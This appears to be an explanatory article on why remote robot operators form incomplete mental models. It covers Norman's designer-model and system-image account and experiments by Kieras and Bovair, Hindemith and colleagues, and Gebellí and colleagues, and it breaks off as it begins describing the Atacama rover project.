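# Mental models of remote robots: why operators who did not design a robot often misunderstand what it can do

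## What a mental model of a robot is, and how a designer's understanding is meant to reach the operator

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do and to decide how to act on it. People form mental models of calculators, refrigerators, aircraft and one another. Robot operators form them too, and depend on them heavily when the robot is remote, meaning they cannot see it directly. Remote robots work in places such as nuclear plants, offshore platforms and the sea floor. The operator may steer the robot by hand, send it a plan, or let it work mostly on its own. Some driverless cars use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself.

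The operator often had no part in designing the robot and knows it only through a screen, a manual, some training and its past behaviour. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) argued that such operators do not necessarily have a clear picture of what their robots can and cannot do, and that this can slow the adoption of robots and harm teamwork between people and machines. The three-page workshop paper, from Heriot-Watt University, proposes a conversational go-between and gives no data to support its claim about adoption. Most of its reasoning comes from earlier work by Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who spent decades studying why people misunderstand ordinary machines.

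*What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychological theory, describes an early version of the idea, a 1943 proposal by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik that the mind constructs "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In the early 1980s, researchers on computer use took up the term and added a practical test, which was whether a person could "run" the model. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report of the US National Research Council, says a user must know enough to try out actions mentally before choosing one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, says a good model should also help people understand a system's limits and boundary conditions.

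### What the robot does and how it works

A hypothetical inspection robot on an industrial site stops whenever it comes to a metal grating. After watching this a few times, an operator infers that the robot stops at gratings. This rule is part of a functional model, which is knowledge of what a robot does and what an operator can make it do.

A structural model is knowledge of how the robot works inside, from which a person can infer how it will behave in new situations. Here, that means knowing how the robot detects drops. Its depth sensor measures the distance to the surface just ahead of the wheels, and its software halts the robot when that distance suddenly increases. Over solid floor the distance hardly changes, but over a grating many of the measurements reach through the gaps to the level below, several metres further down. The robot therefore halts at a grating just as it would at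 the edge of a platform.

On an ordinary day, an operator with either piece of knowledge will send the robot around the gratings, but the difference between the two matters when something changes.

| New situation | Prediction from "it stops at gratings" | Prediction from "the sensor reads gaps as drops" |
|---|---|---|
| A second grating elsewhere on the site | Stops | Stops |
| A grating under a rubber mat | Stops, or no clear prediction | Crosses, because the sensor meets a solid surface |
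| Wooden decking with wide gaps | No prediction | Stops |
| A grating with a very fine mesh | Stops | Depends on how small a gap the sensor can resolve |
| An open hatch | No prediction | Stops |
| An open hatch, after the operator has switched off the automatic halt | No prediction | Drives in |

The dangerous case is the hatch with the halt switched off. An operator who is tired of the stops and knows only the functional rule would conclude that a setting that suppresses them just removes a nuisance. Anyone who knows about the sensor can work out that the same setting removes the robot's protection against real edges. At the fine mesh, an operator who knows about the sensor can tell that its resolution matters, but can't predict what the robot will do without knowing that resolution.

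*A Principled Design for an Integrated Computational Environment* (diSessa, 1985) describes the same pattern in pocket calculators. A user can do arithmetic by treating the plus key as part of writing down a sum and the equals key as a request for the answer. With only this understanding, the user can't predict what happens after pressing 1, plus, plus, which on some calculators sets up a repeated calculation with a constant. The user also can't work out how to recover after pressing plus instead of minus, because recovery depends on the calculator's internal state, which the user has no picture of.

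diSessa hoped that beginners would start from functional knowledge and patchworks of partial explanation, and move to a structural model as their needs grew. Structural models take a good deal of learning before they help with even simple events, and people run them slowly in their heads. They are also a poor guide to planning, because people frame their goals in functional terms. A programmer who wants to pass information between two procedures thinks of using a variable because variables commonly serve that purpose, and hardly considers how a variable works inside. An operator planning tomorrow's inspection is in much the same position, and mainly needs to know where the robot will stop.

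Structural knowledge can also go wrong, less obviously, when it assumes that the device is working. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, who studied how people reason about devices such as a door buzzer, held that a person should describe each component only by its inputs and outputs, leaving out the purpose of the whole device. Otherwise the model works only while the device is intact (summarised in Smith and Collins, 1983, *Applied Cognitive Science*). For example, thinking of the depth sensor as "the part that keeps the robot from falling" doesn't help an operator once mud covers the lens. If the operator instead thinks of it as "distance in, halt out if the distance jumps", they can at least ask what distance the sensor reports when its lens is muddy, and what the software does with that reading.

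*Mental models*, a set of university course notes, summarizes the usual advice that functional models are good for everyday use, while structural models are good for breakdowns but hard to acquire from use alone. Operators who learn a robot mainly by running it may therefore spend hundreds of hours learning more rules for using it without learning how it works.

### Where the distinction comes from

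Robotics researchers tend to credit this pair of terms to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, for example, cite his 1980 article *Mental Models in Cognitive Science*. The credit looks misplaced. According to its abstract, the article contrasts mental models with visual images and propositions. Its larger claim is about how people reason. Told that some of the parents are drivers and that all of the drivers are scientists, people conclude that some of the parents are scientists. Johnson-Laird held that they do this by building a model of the situation, without applying rules of formal logic. His theory does mention structure, but as a property of all mental models, not as a way to divide them into two kinds. *What are mental models?* explains that a mental model has the same structure as whatever it represents, much as an architect's model does.

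The division that robotics uses can be traced more clearly to research on human-computer interaction. In 1981 and 1983, Richard Young compared two ways of understanding a calculator. One was a "surrogate", a working picture of the machine's registers and of what each key does to their contents. The other was a mapping from the steps of an arithmetic problem to the keys that carry them out. Smith and Collins report that Young thought people normally use the mapping. De Kleer and Brown argued that a model meant to explain everything a device does must be structural. By 1985 diSessa had drawn on all three, contrasted "functional models" with structural ones by name, and listed what each was good for.

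The wording has changed since then. *User Modelling 2005* (2005), a set of teaching slides, describes a structural model as knowledge of how the system works and a functional model as knowledge of how to use it. The robotics papers use "functional model" to mean an understanding of what the robot does. Knowing how to use a calculator is nearly the same as knowing what it does, because it does nothing until someone presses a key. But a robot that moves on its own does a great deal without being told to, so an operator may know every command and still be surprised by its behavior.

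Robotics applies the term "mental model" to both kinds, but *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reserves it for knowledge of how a system works and classifies memorised command sequences and general methods separately. By that standard, an operator who knows only that the robot stops at gratings has no mental model of it.

### Situation awareness, trust and neighbouring terms

Situation awareness is knowing the robot's current position, state and surroundings. An operator who knows that the robot is standing at the north end of the third level, with half its battery left and a grating in front of it, may still have no idea why it stopped. Conversely, an engineer who knows the depth sensor thoroughly may be looking at a frozen map and not realize that the robot has reached a grating. An up-to-date display would help the engineer but wouldn't explain the stop to the operator. *Model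 Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), on robots that share control with a user, draws a related distinction by assuming that the user has a model of the world as well as a model of the robot's capabilities.

Trust is a willingness to rely on the robot. Overtrust means relying on it more than its abilities warrant, and undertrust means relying on it less. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* plausibly treats the user's mental model as one influence on trust, but trust can change when understanding does not. An operator might decide the robot is unreliable after it repeatedly stops at gratings, even though its sensor and software are working as designed. Physical distance may also affect trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people often trusted remote robots less than robots in the same place as them. Researchers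 who want to know what an explanation changes therefore have to measure trust and understanding separately. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed online participants short videos of robots on an inspection task and measured their mental models, their confidence in their own understanding, and their trust in the robot.

Transparency is the degree to which a user can find out why a system did what it did. It is a property of the robot and its interface, so it can be high even if the user never looks for an explanation. Common ground is the knowledge and beliefs that partners in a joint activity think they share. For example, a day-shift operator who has learned to avoid gratings may consider this common ground with the night-shift operator, even if the night-shift operator doesn't know it.

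### What people's models are like

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) concluded that most people's understanding of the devices they use is surprisingly meagre, and full of gaps and inconsistencies. He had watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and had studied the piloting of aircraft. Textbook descriptions can make mental models seem much neater than he found them to be.

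He made six observations about mental models. They are incomplete. People have only a limited ability to run them. They are unstable, because people forget details, particularly when they have not used a system for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are "unscientific", in that people keep up superstitious habits that take little effort and save thought. Finally, they are parsimonious, in that people will perform extra physical steps to avoid mental planning, especially when those steps let one simple rule cover several devices.

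Norman's calculator study shows what he meant by superstition. He asked reasonably experienced users of three types of calculator to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems, and questioned them afterwards. Only the simplest type needed clearing before each new problem, but people cleared all three, often pressing the clear key several times. One explained that sometimes a press "doesn't register". In the middle of a problem, the same uncertainty made people avoid the key for fear of erasing too much. Norman did not think the extra presses were stupid, because they work on every calculator and spare the user from remembering which type needs clearing.

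His evidence is observational, and he describes some of it as informal, so it does not show how common each failing is. Still, the people he observed were experienced users of a machine they held in their hands, with a few dozen keys at most. Robot operators face harder versions of the same conditions. An emergency robot may sit unused for months, so its operator has plenty of time to forget how it works. One operator may also have to run several robots because, as Chiyah Garcia and colleagues point out, no single machine can yet do all the jobs that an offshore emergency requires. The operator could easily confuse a ground robot that halts at gratings with another that drives straight over them. Superstitious habits may also do more harm with a robot. An operator who always backs the robot up a metre from a grating before trying again, because that once seemed to work, uses up battery and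 time without learning anything.

Norman added that a person's model includes how certain they are of each part, and that people often doubt knowledge that is correct. He also wanted the parts of the model that a person can consult to correspond to things they can observe in the machine, which he called observability. This is easy to achieve with a pair of scissors, but with a robot at another site it depends almost entirely on what the screen displays.

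### Designer's model, system image and user's model

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes how a designer's understanding is supposed to reach a user. It distinguishes two mental models and a physical system image. The designer's model is the builders' understanding of the system, and the user's model is the understanding that a user forms. The system image lies between them and consists of everything about the system that the user can perceive: its controls and displays, behaviour, error messages and documentation.

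The designer's model influences the user's model only indirectly. The designer builds a machine based on their own understanding, and the user forms an understanding from what the machine presents. The two match only if the system image supports the right interpretation. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) presents the same account as a triangle, with designer, product and user at the corners. The designer expects the user's model to be identical to their own but cannot talk to the user, so all communication has to happen through the system image.

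Norman's best-known example of an image that fails is his own refrigerator. It had one thermostat and one cooling unit, but its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", as if each compartment had its own cooling system. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so changing either altered both temperatures. The manual also told owners to wait 24 hours after each adjustment for the temperature to settle. Norman was convinced that he had the correct structural model, but he still could not set the temperatures accurately, because he had no way to tell which control did which job or where the temperature sensor was.

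### The argument about remote robots

With the robot in place of the refrigerator, the case for expecting operators to misunderstand their machines has four premises.

1. The designer has a fuller model of the robot than the operator has.
2. The operator receives the designer's understanding only through the system image.
3. What the system image displays fits several different models of the robot.
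4. Distance removes evidence that would correct a wrong model.

The conclusion is that operators misjudge what the robot can do, and that their work with it and its adoption suffer.

The designer's advantage in premise 1 is real, but it is safest to claim it only for the robot's mechanism at the time of delivery. The people who built the grating robot chose the depth sensor and wrote the halting rule, so they know why it stops, but they may never have seen the site. The operator may know that half the walkways on the third level are open grating and that the maintenance crew covers them with mats in winter. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that environments and users vary so much that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model of the task. Designing a system also doesn't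 guarantee understanding its use. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* raises the possibility that someone who designs a system and later uses it will end up with two separate understandings of it. Some robots also adapt their behaviour after delivery, so the designer's knowledge goes out of date.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. When the robot halts at a grating, the halt is consistent with the truth about the depth sensor, but also with the belief that metal disturbs the robot's compass, that its wheels cannot grip an open surface, or that somebody has marked gratings as forbidden on its map. Depending on which of these they believe, operators might keep the robot away from steel plate, order softer tyres, or look for the map editor. Further halts at gratings will not correct them, because every one of these beliefs predicts such halts. A halt at wooden decking, or a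 smooth run across solid steel, would help to tell these explanations apart. But an operator who has learned to steer round trouble may never collect that evidence, so good routine practice can leave a wrong model uncorrected for years.

People with different mental models of the same system can do equally well on some problems. In an experiment by Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner, which Smith and Collins describe, one group was taught that electric current is like water in pipes, and another that it is like a crowd moving down a corridor. A resistor was a constriction in the pipe for the first group and a gate for the second. Both groups then compared currents and voltages in circuits with two batteries or two resistors. The crowd group answered more accurately when the resistors were side by side, since two gates let more people through than one. The groups did not differ on the other kinds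 of problem, so testing them only on those would not have shown that they pictured electricity differently.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues illustrate premise 4 by noting that a remote robot typically appears to its operator as a moving dot on a screen. When a robot is close by, people can work out some of its abilities by looking at it. Someone standing next to the grating robot can see the open metal under its front wheels and the sensor pointing down at it, and could throw a mat over the grating to see what happens. A remote operator sees only that the dot has stopped. The cause could be the compass, the wheels or the map, but it could also be a lost radio link, a flat battery, a jammed axle or a robot that is waiting for its next instruction. Norman used the term "Gulf of Evaluation" for the difficulty of judging from a system's display whether it has done what the user wanted. He noted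 that delay widens the gulf, because users may have forgotten the details of what they did by the time the result arrives. The refrigerator, with its 24-hour wait, had this problem even though it was in the owner's kitchen.

So being close to the robot does not guarantee good evidence, and a remote operator can still get it. The dot is a poor display, but many remote robots send back video. A person beside the robot sees the grating but not the reading of several metres that reached the software. A screen could show the operator that reading, which would almost give away the answer. Premise 4 is therefore best read as a claim about the displays that operators usually get.

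The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which give a reason to expect wrong models but no evidence that those models harm work or adoption. Norman himself thought that conceptual models probably matter only while people are learning a system or working out what has gone wrong with it, and that experts can usually do without them. If he was right, an operator with a wrong idea about gratings may do competent inspections for years, and the mistake would cause harm only when someone left a hatch open.

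### Manuals and training

One objection to premise 2 is that designers also write manuals, run courses and answer questions by phone. A single sentence in a manual, stating that the depth sensor reads gaps as drops, would clear up the confusion about the gratings.

Norman counts documentation as part of the system image, along with instruction manuals, help facilities and error messages, and in 2013 he added websites and help lines. Users have to interpret a manual too, so it does not give them direct access to the designer's understanding. Norman also noted that people do not always read documentation, which leaves them to work out most, perhaps all, of what they need to know from the machine itself.

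The reply depends partly on how "system image" is defined. If it includes everything about the system that a user can perceive, premise 2 can hardly be false, and the dispute is then about what manuals contain and whether anyone absorbs it. Good manuals help. In a 1982 study summarised by Smith and Collins, people assembled a simple circuit with a battery, a switch and a bulb. Some received only the assembly steps, and others also received an explanation of the circuit's structure or function. People given either explanation read the steps faster, followed them more accurately, remembered them better and were better at finding the fault in a broken version. Many manuals have no such explanation. The refrigerator's instructions gave recommended settings but left out the mechanism, and Norman complained that they seemed deliberately opaque. A robot manual that says "do not route over gratings"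 would be accurate but would give the operator only the functional rule.

In-person training is harder to fit into Norman's account. He describes a user who has a product on the kitchen counter and no way to reach its designer. The buyer of an industrial robot may get a week with the engineers who built it, and an engineer who hears an operator blame the compass can correct the mistake immediately, which a manual cannot do. In 1986 Norman did not list training as part of the system image; he treated it as a way to change the human side of the interface. Premise 2 is therefore too strong when designers teach operators in person. But the benefit may not last, since Norman had observed that people forget, and the operator on duty two years later may have learned about the robot from a colleague who remembers only that it stops at gratings.

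## How operators learn what a machine does and how it works: experiments from a control panel to household robots

People start to form a mental model of a robot before they use it, based on its shape, its voice and the robots they know from films. Training and use then add to that model or correct it. Psychologists and roboticists have run experiments on this process with students, online volunteers and hospital staff, but rarely with people who operate remote robots for a living.

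### Expectations before first use

Ososky, Philips and colleagues (2013), in *A Picture Is Worth A Thousand Mental Models*, asked novices about a robot teammate in an imaginary military scenario. People who pictured something like a human or an animal believed they knew more about the robot and how the team would work than people who pictured something else. People with more video game experience also believed they knew more. Because the robot did not exist, the study could not test whether these beliefs were accurate.

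People's expectations of real robots are regular enough for a computer to predict them from a robot's appearance. In *Singing the Body Electric*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024) used a collection of ratings of 165 robots built for social interaction. About 30 people had rated each robot from still images, on scales from −3 to 3 for its warmth, its competence, the discomfort it caused, and its abilities to perceive, touch and communicate without words. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the average ratings from 59 hand-coded features, such as height and the presence of a mouth. For comparison, they used the overall average rating as the prediction for every robot.

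The features cut the mean squared error from 1.42 to 0.38 for touch and from 0.45 to 0.18 for nonverbal communication. For competence, which was harder to predict, the error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. A model given only the image did about as well as one given the hand-coded features. A robot's looks therefore strongly influence whether people expect it to touch things and gesture, but have less influence on how capable they think it is.

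Dennler and colleagues did not compare the ratings with what the robots could really do, so their results show that first impressions are predictable but not whether they are accurate. They cite an earlier experiment in which people mistakenly expected robots that spoke to be better at handling objects, although the two abilities are technically unrelated. Operators may likewise overestimate how well a remote robot can use its gripper if the robot answers them in fluent sentences. Fiction also contributes to first impressions. When asked what a robot resembled, people sometimes named a character, such as Rosie from *The Jetsons*.

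### A control panel with and without an explanation

In a classic experiment, Kieras and Bovair (1983) gave 40 people a control panel with a power switch, a three-position knob, two push buttons and four lights, and asked them to make the last light flash. They described it in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a technical report that became a journal article the following year.

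Twenty of the participants first learned how the device worked inside through a story based on *Star Trek*. In the story, the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The knob connected one accumulator to the phasers, and that accumulator's button released its energy. One light showed that the booster was receiving power and working, and another showed the same for the main accumulator, but the secondary accumulator had no light. Learners had a diagram of the system on the wall and had to pass a quiz. The reading and quiz took them 19 minutes on average. The other twenty participants got no explanation of how the device worked inside.

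Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for when a component had failed. They practised each procedure until they got it right three times in a row. People who had been given the explanation needed an average of 194 seconds per procedure, and the rote learners needed 270. Over ten procedures that saved a little under 13 minutes, which was less time than the explanation had taken. Most of the saving came from the first procedure and the two in which people first had to deal with a failed accumulator by switching to the other one.

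A week later, the people with the explanation chose a correct procedure in 78 per cent of trials and the rote learners in 71 per cent. The two groups differed more in efficiency. Kieras and Bovair had added useless steps to four of the procedures. When the booster failed, for example, the official routine was to set the knob and press the firing button before reporting a fault, even though the unlit booster light already showed that nothing could fire. After a week, people with the explanation skipped such steps 48 per cent of the time when they could, and rote learners 16 per cent.

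The explanation also made one kind of mistake more common. People who had it sometimes reported the device dead without pressing the firing button, having wrongly concluded that it could not work. This mistake made up 28 per cent of their errors (roughly 49 cases), compared with 5 per cent of the rote learners' errors (roughly 15 cases).

Both groups did badly when the phasers themselves had failed. The main accumulator's light was on, so a failure to fire could only mean that the phasers were broken and that the second accumulator would not help. Yet 90 per cent of the rote learners tried it, as did about 80 per cent of the people with the explanation, who had the structural knowledge to see that it was pointless. Both groups seem to have reduced the malfunction procedures to the single rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up.

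Kieras and Bovair suspected that the explanation helped because it let people work out the steps they had not memorised. To check this, they ran a second experiment in which ten people had to discover the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the explanation took 7.4 actions on average to fire the phasers, where the minimum was 7. Four of the five without it took 26 actions on average to find a procedure that needs 5. On the first malfunction, the averages were 9.8 actions with the explanation and 46.6 without it.

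The recordings show why. People with the explanation gave reasons such as a component not getting power. People without it worked from left to right or tried every combination. All five called the device random or unreliable at some point, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. With practice they caught up, needing 8.2 actions on average on their third pass through the malfunctions, about the same as the other group's 8.4 on its second. However, three of the five ran out of time before their performance had settled.

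### Which facts about the inside helped

The *Star Trek* lesson had combined an entertaining story, general principles and a map of the connections. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) separated these three elements in an experiment with 30 people, who again had to work out the procedures without help.

One group received the full lesson. A second received the same map of connections without the story or any explanation of what the components were for, so the "phaser bank" became a "pulser". A third received the story and its imaginary physics, including a matter–antimatter power source and rings of stored energy, but no information about the controls. The last group received no explanation.

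Both groups with the map averaged 6.3 actions per situation. The group given only the story and physics averaged 17.7, and the group given no explanation averaged 24.3. This last difference was not statistically significant, but with only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Knowing which control acted on which path greatly reduced the number of actions, and adding the story or the purpose of the components did not reduce it further.

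The useful part of a structural model can be quite shallow. Kieras and Bovair argued that knowing how a device works inside helps only if users need to work out what to do and couldn't do so without that knowledge. Most people can make a phone call without knowing how a telephone exchange works. Kieras and Bovair expected the knowledge to matter when someone encounters a new device, looks for a fault, pursues an unusual goal, keeps a machine running despite a failure, or returns to it after a long gap. Operators of emergency robots routinely face several of these situations.

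For the inspection robot that stops at gratings, the equivalent of the map is that the depth sensor feeds the halting rule and that a certain setting disconnects the two. The sensor's optics are closer to the rings of stored energy. An engineer who wants to explain the robot properly might easily spend the training session on the optics instead of the connection between the sensor and the rule.

### Telling people about a robot's architecture

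The panel was easy to learn because its power either flowed or did not, and its lights showed the state of most of its parts. A robot is harder to learn because its behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its controls, and people can mistake it for something that perceives as they do. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested whether lay people could use technical information about a robot.

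The robot learned the names of objects that a person held up to its camera. It identified each object by reading a black-and-white marker stuck to it, much as a phone reads a QR code, and stored the spoken name with the marker's number. It could not recognise the objects themselves. Its software accepted only certain sentences, and only in a fixed order.

The researchers analysed the answers of 122 people in the United States, who watched online videos of a user making a mistake with a robot. In one video, the user held up a cup with the marker turned away from the camera. In another, the user said "It is a cup" when the software could process only "This is a cup". In the third, the user gave the name before showing the cup. Each time, the robot announced that something had gone wrong and stopped, and the viewers had to explain why.

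Some viewers first watched an instruction video about the robot's camera, markers, speech recognition and sequence of steps. Others saw a live display next to each interaction, with boxes drawn around the markers in the camera image, a transcript with rejected sentences in red, and an icon for the current step. A third group had both aids, and a fourth had neither.

Across the three errors combined, people given both the instruction and the display explained significantly more errors than any other group, while neither aid alone reliably improved explanations. The turned-away marker was a partial exception, because people given only the instruction also explained it better than people given no information.

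Hindemith and colleagues suggest that each aid supplied what the other lacked, since people learned from the instruction what the display meant and could see from the display when the instruction applied. This is plausible and would explain why a good lecture about a robot can be of so little use to someone who then watches a moving dot. However, the experiment did not test the explanation directly, and no participant had to operate the robot.

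The kind of error also mattered. Viewers explained the turned-away marker far more often than the other two errors, and more than half of those who explained it had noticed the problem in the interaction itself. The wrong sentence and the wrong order look like good behaviour to people, and viewers who caught them mostly did so by remembering an earlier video in which everything had gone well. A liking for technology made no measurable difference.

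In a follow-up, *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) built a robot control system called FAMILIAR, which was meant to be simple enough for lay people to understand. It consisted of a set of behaviours, each with conditions that had to hold before the robot would carry it out. For example, the robot began to follow the user's on-screen figure once that figure was in sight and the user had typed a suitable command.

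This time participants operated the robot, in a simulated apartment on a web page. They had 30 minutes to lead it to three places and teach it the name of each. All 81 watched an eight-minute video about the system. About half then programmed the robot's routine themselves by filling in a form with the help of a tutorial, while the rest watched a video of the finished routine. About half of each group also had a live display in which conditions turned green or red as the robot worked.

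Programming the routine raised scores on a final knowledge test, chiefly on questions about behaviours, while the live display did not measurably raise them. But the people who had only the display did best at the task, with 81 per cent teaching the robot all three places, compared with 65 per cent of those with neither aid and 60 per cent of each group that did the programming. With about 20 people per group, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The programming also had a drawback, since 14 of the 18 people who taught the robot no places were in the programming groups, and some of them never got through the form.

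Successful participants did know more about the architecture, and Hindemith and colleagues concluded that such knowledge improves the interaction. This is doubtful because they tested participants' knowledge after the task. People who succeeded had watched more of the robot's behaviours run from start to finish, so their success may have produced the knowledge. The scores were also low. Each question offered three statements, so guessing would earn about 33 per cent, and the group with neither aid averaged 39 per cent.

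In some of the failures, people typed to the robot as if it were a chatbot and assumed it would always answer. The researchers blamed their own interface, a chat window they had modelled on WhatsApp to make it feel familiar. People who rated the robot as more humanlike were less likely to finish the task, although the paper gives the p-value as 0.016 in one place and 0.052 in another. In Norman's terms, the designers had put a misleading cue into the system image, and eight minutes of accurate explanation did not correct the impression it gave.

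### Five weeks with a patrol robot

Half an hour gives operators little time to get to know a robot they may work with for years. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants through five weeks with a robot that patrolled a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients. It sent an alert to the staff's phones when it detected someone lying on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

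The staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot before a hands-on tutorial, immediately after it, and then weekly, rating their confidence in each answer. Four of the questions were functional, in the vocabulary of mental models, such as what to do when something blocks the robot's way. Staff could learn these answers in the tutorial or on the job. The other two were structural and asked how the robot detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. Staff could learn those answers only by pressing an "explain me more" button during a relevant alert.

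The robot treats a door as closed when it can find no path into the room, and does not look for the door itself. A linen trolley left in the doorway would presumably set off the same alarm, and a nurse who believed that the robot looked for door handles would not know why.

| | Tested understanding | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Topics the tutorial covered, before and after it | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
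| Topics the tutorial left out, before and after it | 0.24 to 0.30 (not significant) | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Correlation with hours of use, learnable topics | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Correlation with hours of use, unlearnable topics | −0.40 | 0.30 |

The scores in the upper two rows run from 0 to 1, and guessing among the five options would give about 0.2. The tutorial taught people what it covered, but it also made them feel they understood things it had never mentioned. After the tutorial, people who used the robot more felt more confident about every kind of topic, but they did not score reliably better on the learnable topics and scored worse on the rest.

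Gebellí and colleagues attribute the fall to the robot's counterintuitive behaviour. Staff guessed how the robot worked, and because nothing in their use of it contradicted the guess, they became surer of it. Many who were moderately sure of an answer said they had guessed it.

The figures need some care because holidays and shift changes left only about 15 people answering each round, and the correlations pool repeated questionnaires from the same people. Hours logged into the phone app are also a loose measure of use. A comparison of people in their first week with people who had worked at least a month showed the same pattern, but no difference was statistically significant. The robot also ran itself most of the time, so the staff had little reason to investigate it. This autonomy makes the study more relevant to remote robots, whose operators increasingly supervise machines that run themselves.

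### Whether use is enough, and whether teaching is

The evidence only partly supports the usual advice that people pick up a functional model by using a machine but need another source for a structural model.

The nursing staff's results fit poorly with the idea that use reliably teaches people what a robot does, because their scores on the learnable questions barely moved over the weeks. One question asked what the robot does after it raises a closed-door alarm. The answer is that it continues its patrol, which anyone could have learned by watching from the corridor, but a nurse who gets the alarm goes to the door, deals with it and returns to other work. Use seems to teach people the parts of a robot's behaviour that they have to look at to do their own job, which for a remote operator are the parts that appear on the screen.

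Operators can partly work out how some machines work without being told. Kieras and Bovair told the rote learners nothing about the inside of the *Star Trek* panel, but most had recognised the power switch when asked to describe the panel afterwards. Some had also worked out that the knob selected different "paths or circuits" and that the lights showed malfunctions. This was a fair start on a structural model, but it was limited to what they could infer from the controls and lights. When the device failed in the think-aloud experiment, people without the explanation blamed the buttons, bulbs and wiring, as though the box contained nothing else. In *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, Rueben, Klow and colleagues studied the same process over a long period with a robot in everyday use, but their aim was to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

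Teaching does not guarantee a correct model either. A couple of the people who passed the quiz on the *Star Trek* panel still talked as if the knob sat between the booster and the accumulators, when it sat after them. Hindemith's viewers mostly needed a live display for the instruction to help. Both results suggest that teaching people how a machine is structured lasts best when they can then see the parts at work. If that is right, a week with the robot's engineers will help operators whose screen shows the depth reading more than operators whose screen shows a dot.

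### How researchers measure a mental model

All of these conclusions depend on how the researchers found out what people had in their heads, and each method can mislead.

The easiest method is self-rating, in which participants mark on a scale how well they understand the robot. This measures their confidence, which is useful to know because an operator who is sure of a wrong answer will act on it without checking. But it is a very poor measure of understanding, as the cases of the imaginary military robot and the nursing staff both show.

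Prediction questions require people to say what the robot will do next. The answers can be marked right or wrong, but they separate functional from structural knowledge only if the situation is new to the person, as a grating under a rubber mat would be to most operators of the inspection robot. In multiple-choice versions, people can also guess correctly, and the wrong options can suggest ideas they didn't already have.

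In fault diagnosis, people see something go wrong and have to explain it. This comes closest to the moments when an operator's understanding matters most, but people can fail either because they misunderstand the robot or because they lack situation awareness. The viewers who had only Hindemith's instruction video may have understood the robot well enough but not known what its software had registered at that moment.

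Researchers can also ask people to describe the machine or draw it, with arrows showing which parts feed which. A drawing would have revealed the misplaced knob immediately. But the request pushes people to produce a structure, and some will invent one that they have never used and will not use again. Asking people to think aloud during the task avoids part of this problem, but it produces a lot of talk from very few people.

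Kieras used a more indirect method, a computer simulation that stored the panel's diagram as a list of facts and had rules for tracing where power could flow. If people reasoned in a similar way, they should pause longer before actions that required more steps of inference in the simulation, and their response times supported this prediction. This is good evidence about how people reasoned, but the method requires a device simple enough for someone to write down everything there is to know about it.

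In *On looking into the black box*, a report that became a journal article in 1986, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the search for mental models and doubted how far it could go. They complained that the term was used everywhere but explicit definitions were surprisingly few, which makes it hard to say what a measurement should capture. Much of the evidence they reviewed was also indirect. Some experiments varied what people knew, and other studies tested whether training on one task carried over to another. In both, researchers observed differences in performance and inferred differences in the mental models behind them.

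People who understand a machine differently can also perform similarly, as they did on some of the Gentners' circuit problems. In the think-aloud experiment, the two groups performed almost equally well by their final passes through the malfunctions, although one had explained the panel in terms of its accumulators and booster, and the other in terms of rules about its lights and buttons.

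## The Atacama rover: scientists in Pittsburgh commanding a robot in Chile

In the autumn of 2004 and again in 2005, scientists in Pittsburgh used a rover called Zoë to search for life in Chile's Atacama desert. NASA paid for most of the project, Life in the Atacama, which tested methods for exploring Mars. Unlike most volunteers in laboratory studies, the scientists had weeks to learn about the robot and could ask engineers about it.

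*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports findings from two years of observing the project. Stubbs's doctoral thesis, *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (2008), gives a fuller account and tests a remedy.

### Two teams and one plan a day

Zoë was a four-wheeled, solar-powered rover with cameras on a mast and a fluorescence imager underneath. The imager sprayed water or dyes on a small patch of ground, shone light on it and photographed any glow. A full set of images, taken with water and every dye, could reveal several biological molecules, including DNA and protein. A reduced set used only water and could reveal only chlorophyll.

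The scientists were biologists, geologists and instrument specialists. Once a day they received the rover's data and sent a plan listing where the rover should stop and what it should do there. A second team, mostly roboticists, was in the desert with the rover. They interpreted the plan, gave the rover its commands, repaired it when it broke and packaged the data for Pittsburgh. The scientists could not correct a plan once the rover had started it, so they usually discovered a mistake only when the data arrived.

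One researcher watched the scientists while one or two others watched the engineers. Altogether they spent 392 hours in Pittsburgh and 480 in Chile. They limited their contact with one another during the fieldwork so that each would see events as the people around her did.

### Common ground with a rover

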